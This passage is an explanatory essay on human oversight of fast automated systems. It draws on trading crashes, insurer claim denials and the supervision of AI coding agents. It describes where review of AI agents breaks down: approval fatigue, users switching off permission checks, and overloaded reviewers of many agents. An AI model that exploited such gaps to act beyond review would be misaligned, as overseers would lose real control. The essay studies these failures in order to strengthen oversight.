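# Keeping human oversight meaningful when automated processes outpace review

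## When is human oversight meaningful, and how does speed defeat it?

Human oversight of an automated process means that people keep track of what a machine is doing and step in when it goes wrong. For example, an operator watches the gauges of a power plant, a risk manager at a bank watches a trading program, and an engineer reads the code that an AI system has written before customers use it. These arrangements assume that the person can keep up with the machine, but in a growing number of places automated systems act faster, or produce more, than the people responsible for them can check.

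Automated processes outpaced human review in financial markets before they did in AI development. Once computers handled most trading, a faulty program could lose a fortune before anyone understood the first alarm, so exchanges and regulators introduced automatic halts, emergency stops and limits on the flow of orders. AI developers now face the same problem because their own systems do much of the work of building the next ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a company figure that AI systems were already writing half of Google's new code by early 2026. We need to define oversight and explain how speed defeats it before asking whether the remedies from finance would help AI developers.

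### Oversight and the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues say that people have oversight of a process to the extent that they understand it and use that understanding to control it. Someone who understands a process fully but cannot change it does not have oversight, and neither does a manager who can stop it but does not know when to. The definition comes from a paper about AI research, but it is not specific to AI.

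Oversight demand is how much oversight a process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to supply it, including expertise, working hours and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it actually gets. This gap can be wide even at a company that employs enough capable reviewers, if it doesn't have them review the work, whether to save money or out of neglect. Review capacity is a narrower term for the amount of work that reviewers can properly check in a given time, which is the part of oversight capacity that automation strains most visibly.

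Chan and colleagues do not say how much oversight AI research needs in absolute terms, because people weigh the drawbacks of oversight differently. They ask only what raises or lowers the need, and automation can do both. It can free researchers from routine work, which gives them more time for checking. AI systems also leave logs that human workers do not, and they can be watched continuously in a way that few employees would accept. But machines generate more experiments, code and decisions per hour, and errors in their work may be harder to spot. Researchers who no longer write the code themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they would need to find a mistake, and a company can use the time automation frees to build faster instead of checking. Determining the net effect requires measurements, and Chan and colleagues wrote the paper largely because those measurements do not exist.

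### Four conditions, and how a reviewer can fail each

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives four conditions that must all hold for human oversight to be meaningful: the reviewer needs usable evidence, enough time to assess it, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. If any is missing, the reviewer's approval is only a formality. These conditions come from conceptual analysis, not experiments.

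An online shop might let a program set its prices and name one clerk to oversee it. If her screen shows how many prices changed today but not what the goods cost the shop, she lacks evidence. If the program changes prices faster than she can read them, she lacks time. If only the owner may switch the program off, and the owner is on a plane, the clerk lacks authority. If her switch stops new price changes but leaves the bad prices on the website, she lacks a way to change the outcome. In all four cases, an inspector who checked only whether the shop had named a human overseer would find nothing wrong.

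Meeting one condition does not make up for missing another, either. An extra hour is little help to a clerk who cannot see the costs. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that oversight should be judged by how well it works in practice, and add that this does not require a person to inspect every action. Automated checks and narrow permissions can help a great deal, provided they keep the important decisions within limits that people can assess.

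When the person gets involved also matters. The clerk might approve each price before it takes effect. A bad price then does no damage unless she agrees to it, but the shop can move only as fast as she reads. She might instead supervise live, watching the program act alone with the power to interrupt it. Or she might review yesterday's log, which works well for errors the shop can undo but poorly for the rest. Because organisations call all three arrangements "oversight", they can easily go from approving each decision to checking a log once a week without anyone announcing the change.

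### The time test

Live supervision works only if the person can finish before the damage is done. Four things have to happen first: someone must detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it. So the test is

time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time to irreversible harm,

with both sides counted from the moment the fault begins, not from the moment an alarm sounds.

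Suppose the shop's program misreads a currency and starts selling below cost. The shop takes 40 orders a minute, ships them at once and loses €50 on each, or €2,000 a minute. Its €60,000 reserve lasts 30 minutes, after which it is bankrupt. The clerk checks the sales screen every 15 minutes. Once she sees something odd, she needs 10 minutes to find the cause, 5 to get her manager's agreement and 3 to take the program offline. If the fault begins just after a check, the program stops 33 minutes later (15 + 10 + 5 + 3), when the shop has already been bankrupt for three minutes.

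On average, she would notice the fault after seven and a half minutes and finish with time to spare, and the shop would survive about four such faults in five. So an arrangement that fails the test in the worst case may still pass it often enough to look sound for years.

Some fixes shorten the left side of the inequality. If the clerk may act without her manager and decides in one minute, the worst case falls to 29 minutes. Other fixes lengthen the right side. A cap of 20 orders a minute halves the rate of loss and gives her an hour. A third kind of fix is a rule that suspends sales once losses reach €10,000. It takes effect after five minutes with nobody watching, and the clerk can then decide what to do without losses growing. Asking her to be quicker will not work indefinitely, because at 400 orders a minute the reserve lasts three minutes, which is less than she needs just to understand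 what is happening.

Passing the test is necessary for live supervision but far from sufficient, because the supervisor may still decide wrongly. When a single action does irreversible harm, the right side is close to zero, so only prior approval or a limit on what the machine can do helps.

The same comparison applies to slower processes. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "control lag", in which important changes to an AI system come faster than people can assess and respond to them. They rightly don't call this a failure in itself, since existing restrictions may already cover the change, and the developer can hold the new version back until the checks are ready. The lag becomes a problem when the developer releases the new version before then.

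### Three ways to outrun a reviewer

Sienicki and Sienicki write that speed, decision volume and complexity all undermine direct review. These three problems call for different remedies.

Speed is the currency fault. One action, or one short burst of actions, does its damage before a person can respond.

Volume can defeat a reviewer even when nothing is urgent. Say the pricing program proposes 600 changes a day, all of which wait for approval, and the clerk can properly check 200. The queue grows by 400 a day. After five working days it holds 2,000 changes, which is ten days of work, and the shop will be tempted to let her approve them in batches. (What tired or overtrusting reviewers do in that position is a subject with its own evidence.)

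Complexity is different because extra time may not solve it. If the program sets prices from hundreds of signals, the clerk can study a price of €41.20 all afternoon without learning whether it is clever or a mistake. Chan and colleagues raise a similar concern about research, where automated work might rely on mathematics that is new to the people checking it.

The available brakes match these problems only roughly. A rate limit caps how much a system may do in a given time. It helps with volume because it can hold output down to what reviewers can check. A circuit breaker helps with speed because it halts activity for a set time when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to notice. A kill switch stops a system at once and keeps it stopped until someone restarts it. It also helps with speed, but only at the last step of the time test, because someone or something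 still has to press it. A tripwire is a limit on some measurement, set in advance, that triggers an agreed response when the system crosses it. It helps with complexity because people can decide what counts as danger before they face it. A mandatory pause is a stop that a rule imposes whether or not anything has gone wrong. It also helps with complexity, because it gives people time to understand work in which nobody has yet found a fault.

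Much of the experience with these brakes comes from finance, so the reader needs a few market terms. An exchange is a marketplace, today mostly a set of computers, that matches buyers and sellers of shares or other assets. An order is an instruction to buy or sell a certain quantity, either at the best price on offer or only at a stated price or better. A trading algorithm is a program that decides when to send, change or cancel orders, usually without a person approving each one. A high-frequency trader is a firm whose algorithms handle very large numbers of orders in tiny fractions of a second, and which typically holds what it buys only briefly. Liquidity is how easily people can buy or sell something without moving its price much. It depends on other traders being willing to take the opposite side, and it can vanish quickly when they cancel their orders.

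### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

The worry that machines may act too fast for people to correct them is older than electronic markets. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, raised it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960. Wiener (1960) concedes that perhaps people can in principle understand any machine they build, sooner or later. But they may understand it only long after it has finished its task, when even sound criticism no longer matters. He compares this to a driver whose car has hit the wall by the time he reacts.

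Wiener also saw that an overseer needs timely information as well as a way to stop the machine. He compared the overseer to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who cannot stand because his body sends back no information about its position. With a machine that handles data faster than people can, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." In his example, a factory programmed for maximum output makes bottles until its owner is bankrupt, six months after he should have stopped production. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere effectively once a machine has started, they had better be quite sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really want.

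In the more lurid parts of the essay, Wiener imagines learning machines in charge of nuclear weapons and revives the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would come to dominate mankind. His main evidence was more modest. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, a checkers program at IBM could beat the man who had programmed it. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) treats the essay as the symbolic beginning of a new way of thinking about people and machines.

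That man was Arthur Samuel, who replied in *Science* in September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes an extract in which he insists that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argues that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer wrote.

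This is a fair answer to Butler, but it does little to address the point about time. The bottle factory has no will and makes exactly what somebody set it to make. Its owner is still ruined, because he learns of his mistake too late.

Samuel's view does suggest a remedy, checking the instructions carefully before starting the machine. Wiener had anticipated this too, and thought automation took away the designer's effective grasp of many of the steps between instruction and result. Checking beforehand is also harder with today's AI models, which acquire much of their behaviour from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

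Two decades later, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and pointed to the good that computers had done. That seems right for those twenty years. But a good record at one speed is weak evidence about another speed, and in the same comments Samuel remarks on the startling growth in computers' speed and complexity since the early 1950s, both of which Wiener's argument depends on.

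### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, though this requirement does not yet apply. A system can be high-risk because of its use (Annex III) or because it belongs to a product that EU safety law already regulates (Annex I).

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, with measures that suit the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. For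 remote biometric identification, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers may lift that requirement for police, migration, border and asylum uses where they consider it disproportionate.

The Article does well on three of the four conditions, which are evidence, authority and the means to change an outcome, but it does not mention time. It also does not limit how many decisions one person may oversee. A regulator could perhaps read both requirements into the word "effectively", but a provider who supplied a clear screen and a working stop button could also claim to have complied, whether or not anyone could reach the button in time.

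These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few weeks before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, a fair example of control lag in a legislature. A system lawfully on the market before the relevant date may stay there without new obligations unless its design changes significantly. The Commission may also limit the oversight requirements for some Annex I systems where other EU product law gives at least equal protection.

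Article 14 of the AI Act also expects overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, find that the Act focuses on the provider and does not adequately address how a system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias. Overseers who are aware of automation bias can still have an interface and a workload that encourage it.

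## What happens to reviewers when there is too much to review?

An overloaded reviewer usually keeps approving things but checks them less closely, so an outside observer may not notice a change. Psychologists have measured this for decades, mostly in radiologists, baggage screeners and students searching pictures on a screen, and researchers have recently begun to measure it in people who supervise AI systems.

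### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias can occur without a heavy workload. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave participants the case files of defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score, and asked them for a decision. The score did not make the decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity. Participants had anchored on the score, so they reproduced the algorithm's pattern.

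Anchoring undermines the usual argument for a second opinion. Suppose a program gets one file in ten wrong, and a reviewer who judged the files on her own would catch nine in ten of those errors. Together they would get one file in a hundred wrong. But if she starts from the program's answer and overturns only one error in ten, they would get nine in a hundred wrong, barely fewer than the ten the program would get wrong without her.

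A heavy workload makes this worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), cites research in which overloaded people fall back on quick, habitual judgements and find it hard to switch to slower thinking in the middle of a task.

### Rare faults and wandering attention

Most of what a reviewer sees is fine, which makes the exceptions harder to catch. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for a target object in images somewhat like those on an airport scanner. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe's group suggested that after a long run of correctly reporting no target, people give up each search a little sooner, until they stop before they would have found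 one.

People miss even rarer targets more often. In a baggage-screening game, players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Expertise does not seem to protect people from the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies have found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Before those studies, Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect mattered in radiology, where readers spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and cited a 2003 study that found no significant effect there.

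A related problem is maintaining vigilance, the ability to stay alert through a long and mostly uneventful watch. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* stresses that signals in vigilance experiments appear briefly and vanish, whereas a scan stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Attention can drift in either case. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

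Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of people supervising an AI agent, a system that uses tools to take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask for its user's permission before it runs a command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one routine request was replaced with a plainly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

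Anthropic had an interest in this result, which it used to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check. The testers were also working on code that was not their own, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking through quickly from the start. Still, only 17% of testers rejected the command when they had just started. Fading vigilance may explain the later decline, but it does not explain why the rate was so low at the start.

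### Losing the skill, keeping the blame

A reviewer who rarely has to intervene gets worse at it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). The more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets and the less she knows about its current state, so she is least prepared when she has to take over. The clerk at the online shop may once have known what everything should cost. After two years of watching a program set prices, she gets only the hardest cases, which the program cannot handle, and must solve them with knowledge she has stopped using.

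Mitchell and colleagues think this is already happening to people who use AI agents, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". The evidence so far is only suggestive. For instance, they cite initial findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI system, but these don't show that programmers lose the ability to find bugs.

The overseer may also take the blame for a failure that she had little power to prevent. In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), M. C. Elish compared her to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the nearest human protects the system and those who built it.

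In 2018 a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in the United States. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, according to The Parliament Magazine. The operator was there to watch the road, so she had some responsibility. But she did not design the arrangement, which left her idle for nearly 20 minutes and then gave her a fifth of a second to act. That fails the time test by a wide margin.

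### Green's case against oversight policies

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to override the algorithm, and some require the human contribution to be "meaningful". Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. He also argues that, because lawmakers assume people can, the policies make flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt and let vendors and agencies escape responsibility for the harm.

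Some evidence also supports the second objection. A 2024 study by Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), found that putting a human in the loop makes people more willing to use an AI system but may make the decisions less accurate.

Green finds that better training, one proposed remedy, helps overseers only to a limited extent. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, consider the evidence mixed and so try to work out the conditions under which oversight succeeds. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists three: overseers must understand the system, have control over it and stay motivated to do the job carefully. Sienicki and Sienicki's four conditions probably should include motivation too, because a reviewer with good evidence, plenty of time, full authority and a working switch may still not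 do the job carefully.

Green does not want to remove people from these decisions. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he wants it to show that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports its proposed form of oversight, and then submit that case to public review. Someone more hopeful about the evidence could accept the same test, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. His pessimism also fits some kinds of work better than others, because an official who wrongly detains a defendant may never find out, while a programmer who approves broken code often learns of it the same day.

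Lawmakers have not clearly followed the advice. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is fast becoming the default safeguard in American policy on AI in government.

### Review in 1.2 seconds

Many American states require a health insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

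Cigna's system, PXDX, checks each test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which the company accepts it. If the patient's diagnosis is not on the list, the claim goes to a doctor, who signs rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said that rejecting 50 claims took ten seconds. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months. If she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

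Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. ProPublica based its account on internal documents and former employees, some of whom it did not name.

If that account is right, the doctors had the authority to stop a rejection but neither the evidence nor the time to know when they should. Fatigue was not the cause. The former executive who developed PXDX told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and require hiring many more doctors. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared, which was unlikely to encourage careful review.

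Appeals were the remaining safeguard, but Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient who did, a physician, waited seven months after his $350 blood test before an independent reviewer found the test justified.

In 2025 a federal judge let part of a proposed class action against Cigna proceed, noting that the company's own rules required a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when they filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

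### Supervising AI agents

Review at a software company can become a formality without anyone intending it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). The developers did much of this work before the agent started, by writing standing instructions, agreeing a plan with the agent and breaking the job into small pieces. They rarely watched an agent as it worked and mostly reviewed the result.

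The developers found reviewing harder than they would have liked. Several said that code they had not written took longer to understand, and whenever they asked the agent for a fix, they had to reread everything because it might have changed something elsewhere. So they skimmed, assumed the agent had done what its plan described, and treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know well. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

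Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair for a prototype that nobody will depend on. For other work, some shortcuts are much better than others. Passing tests are decent evidence if somebody has checked the tests, but skimming makes it easy to miss rare faults. The sample was also small, with 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the interviewers. They gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to skip live monitoring. Longer tasks would leave more to review at the end.

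Anthropic has published figures on a much larger group, the users of Claude Code, who approve 97% of its permission requests. Nearly all of those requests may be harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But when the agent presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because users may reject a plan only because they want a different design. Still, people evidently do object when they are shown something they can understand and have an opinion about.

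Many users also turn off the requests. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point used a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company had earlier described the cause as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

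Mitchell and colleagues add that the user of an agent has conflicting roles, because she wants the task finished but must also decide whether to interrupt it. They also see a possible feedback loop, because developers commonly train models on human feedback. If careless approvals enter the training data, later models may learn from them as if they had been carefully considered.

When several agents work at once, their requests go to the same few people. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers. Oversight is saturated when there is more to check than reviewers can handle. Further alerts are then useless because nobody is free to read them.

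Suppose each agent makes 40 requests a day and a reviewer can properly check 200. Five agents fill her day, and with ten she has half the time she needs. Agents that work together also exchange messages, which may need checking even if each agent behaves well alone. Five agents can form 10 pairs, but ten can form 45, so doubling the number of agents may more than double the work. Reid and colleagues offer an analytical framework, not a measurement. How many agents a reviewer can handle will depend heavily on how much the agents interact.

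### Which remedies have worked?

Making people slow down has mostly been a disappointing remedy for hasty approvals. When Wolfe's group gave participants "speeding tickets" for answering a visual search too fast, the participants still missed many of the rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that the participants may have just waited before starting to search. A forced delay doesn't ensure that reviewers use the extra time to review.

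Letting people correct an answer worked better. Fleck and Mitroff had 20 young adults look for a tool in 1,400 arrays of pictures, and gave half of them a key that reversed their previous answer. When only 2% of the arrays contained a tool, the group with the key missed 10% of the tools, compared with 31% for the group without it. Many people who wrongly pressed "no" recognised the tool just afterwards.

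An agent could similarly hold each approved command for a few seconds so that the user can retract it. This would help someone who pressed approve too quickly, but not someone who wasn't paying attention. The experiment was also small, with ten people in each group. Becker and colleagues reviewed nearly two decades of further attempts and still call the problem stubborn.

Staff at Knight Capital and Citigroup missed or dismissed warnings before two expensive trading failures. Filtering out harmless alerts saves reviewers time, and it might also help them catch the dangerous ones, which become less rare among the alerts that remain. Fleck and Mitroff found that people without the key missed 19% of the tools when 10% of arrays contained one. As a rough estimate, if 20 requests in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who performed like these searchers would miss about six of them, but only about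 four if a filter first removed 800 harmless requests. If the filter also let three of the 20 dangerous requests skip review, the gain would disappear.

The numbers for commands will differ from those for pictures, but a filter clearly has to be good, and the ones people make for themselves often aren't. Nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written standing permissions that in effect allow any command.

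Reviewers can also commit to an answer before they see the machine's, which targets anchoring directly. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people, alongside designs that made people wait for an AI's suggestion or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations from the AI did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that wants happy users will be tempted to drop them. Committing first also means doing much of the work twice, which is impractical for a clerk who already gets more price changes than she can check.

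Adding a second reviewer has had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. Detection of rare targets rose only when the group inserted bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also raised false alarms.

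Becker and colleagues helped people find more rare targets while keeping false alarms low. They had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the real trials, and added 50 trials with feedback. About half the students got these in one burst, while the rest got planted Ts scattered among the real trials. Both groups found more of the real Ts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Airports do something similar by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags, mainly to train and monitor screeners. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better in breast screening than having two people read each scan.

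A software company could plant dangerous requests in its developers' daily work, and Anthropic's experiment shows how to do so without any risk that the command will run. Choosing what to plant is difficult. When Becker and colleagues had people search for two different letters, planting one letter did little to help them find the other, so developers might get better at spotting only the dangers that someone had thought of in advance.

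## How did automated trading outrun the people in charge of it?

Regulators have reconstructed several failures of automated trading almost minute by minute, so the time test can be applied to them. Three of the best documented are the Flash Crash of 2010, a faulty software update at Knight Capital in 2012 and a mistyped order at Citigroup in 2022. People were on duty in all three cases, and at Knight and Citigroup they had warnings before the losses began.

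### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell more than 5% in a few minutes and then recovered almost as fast. The fall appeared first in E-mini futures. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now, and an E-mini's value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Each contract was worth about $55,000 that day. Big investors use E-minis to hedge, or protect themselves against losses. For example, a fund that owns shares can sell E-minis and profit from them if share prices fall.

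Investors were already nervous about European government debt. Standing orders to buy E-minis fell from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion by early afternoon in New York, according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a summary of the official findings in the trade publication FOW.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which the press named as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' description of the program, which aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The sale took about 20 minutes. Within the previous year, the company had spread a sale at least as large over five hours, with people placing some of the orders.

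Tying sales to volume is sensible on a normal day, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts around. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders buy those 1,800 and resell them to each other five times, they add 9,000 to the volume, and the program sells an extra 810 contracts a minute later, even though nobody new has wanted to own any.

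Something like this seems to have happened. High-frequency traders first bought about 3,300 more contracts than they sold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they cut that position by about 2,000, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total, and the price fell about 3%. Then, in the 15 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, and the price fell another 1.7%. By then, FOW reports, only $58 million of buy orders remained, less than 1% of the morning's level.

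The last stage took about half a second. Many investors leave stop orders in the market, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a set level. They are meant to limit losses, but when buyers are scarce, each one can push the price down far enough to set off the next. CME's chairman described this chain to a Senate subcommittee two weeks later (Duffy (2010), in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*). When the index future fell to 1,062 points, a stop order to sell 150 contracts pushed it to 1,060.25. That set off more stop orders, which took it to 1,059. Another order for 150 contracts then pushed it to 1,056, and more stop orders were waiting below that price.

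At 2:45:28 computers at CME, the Chicago company that runs the E-mini market, stopped matching buyers with sellers for five seconds. A CME rule called Stop Logic paused trading if stop orders were about to move the price by more than 6 points, or roughly half a percent. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause. The market reopened at 1,056.75 and rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes. By 3:08 the price was nearly back to its level before the plunge.

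This pause was automatic. Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what has gone wrong, but long enough for trading programs to place new orders and for a few people to notice that the price looks low. Duffy gives the pause much of the credit for the recovery. The timing supports him, though with a single crash we can't rule out that the selling was about to end anyway. The recovery didn't depend on removing the big seller. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 as prices rose, finishing at about 2:51.

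### Shares for a penny

The five-second pause applied only to E-minis, and many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms' own programs also shut down automatically when prices moved too far, and staff then had to decide whether to restart them. They wondered whether the prices were errors in the data and whether their computers could cope with the volume. Some feared that there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. A few firms went back to trading by hand, but could handle only a small number of shares that way.

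Each firm's pause was prudent, but together the pauses removed buyers just when sellers needed them. Some sell orders met "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers had posted to satisfy a duty to quote something, without expecting anyone to accept them. At 2:47:54, more than two minutes after E-minis had begun to recover, shares in the consulting company Accenture traded for one cent. The New York Stock Exchange had already slowed trading in Accenture, but Duffy believes that this sent orders to other exchanges with even fewer buyers. The preliminary report by the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), records that some people thought the slowdowns had driven orders away, while others thought they had attracted buyers (CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*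 (2010)).

After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's own regulator cancelled the trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, which came to more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. This reversed some of the harm, but the rule was crude. Someone who had sold at 65% below the earlier price got the shares back, while someone who had sold at 55% below did not. The prospect of cancellations also discouraged buyers during the crash, because a firm that bought one share cheaply and sold another to balance the risk might later have only one of the two trades cancelled.

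### What caused the crash?

Regulators took months to explain the crash, which had lasted minutes. Twelve days afterwards, CFTC and SEC staff had only "working hypotheses". They had found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, but could not completely rule them out. Computers could trade in microseconds, while investigators had to collect and reconcile records that firms kept in different forms.

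The final report came out on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. It identified the fund's sale as the main trigger, on a day when the market was already short of buyers.

CME Group (2010) objected the next day. It described the sale as a legitimate hedge, carried out in small orders that adapted to the market. The 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. The fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and it did more than half of its selling while prices were rising.

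These percentages understate the size of the sale, because total volume counts a contract again each time traders pass it on. It is fairer to compare the fund with other investors who were reducing their holdings, rather than reselling what they had bought seconds earlier. According to the regulators, such investors sold about 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45, and investors on the other side bought about 50,000. The fund's 35,000 made up more than two-fifths of that selling. Without the fund, there would have been about 45,000 contracts for sale and buyers for 50,000, if everyone else had behaved the same way. Others might have behaved differently, but CME's figures are still weak evidence that the fund's program was not to blame.

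FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that Waddell & Reed also denied that its trades were disruptive. The firm believed the market normally absorbed trades of that size easily. That may be true, but conditions that afternoon were not normal. Several traders who spoke to Euromoney's *Securities trading* column were not convinced by the regulators' explanation either.

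High-frequency traders were the other main suspects. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every account's E-mini trades on 6 May and the three days before it, looking at how traders' holdings changed from second to second as the price moved. This relationship changed during the crash for slower market makers, who also buy and resell within the day, but not for high-frequency traders.

This is good evidence that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash by suddenly changing their behaviour, but their usual behaviour may still have made it worse. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts net during those four days, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 and could only pass it on. The study is not fully independent of the official account, because an early version informed the regulators' report and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

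In 2015 the US Justice Department charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. He had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel before anyone could accept them. This is called spoofing, and it makes other traders think more people want to sell than actually do. Prosecutors alleged he had used a spoofing program on the day of the crash and contributed to the imbalance between sell and buy orders. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

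Sarao's guilty plea established that he broke the law, but not that he caused the crash. He turned the program off a few minutes before the steepest part of the fall, and he had spoofed on many other days without anything similar happening. He probably made a fragile market somewhat worse. His case also shows how hard the crash was to diagnose. Two weeks after it, Duffy told the Senate that CME's review had found no evidence of improper or illegal activity, and prosecutors charged Sarao five years later.

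### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because a technician had failed to update one of eight servers. These details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

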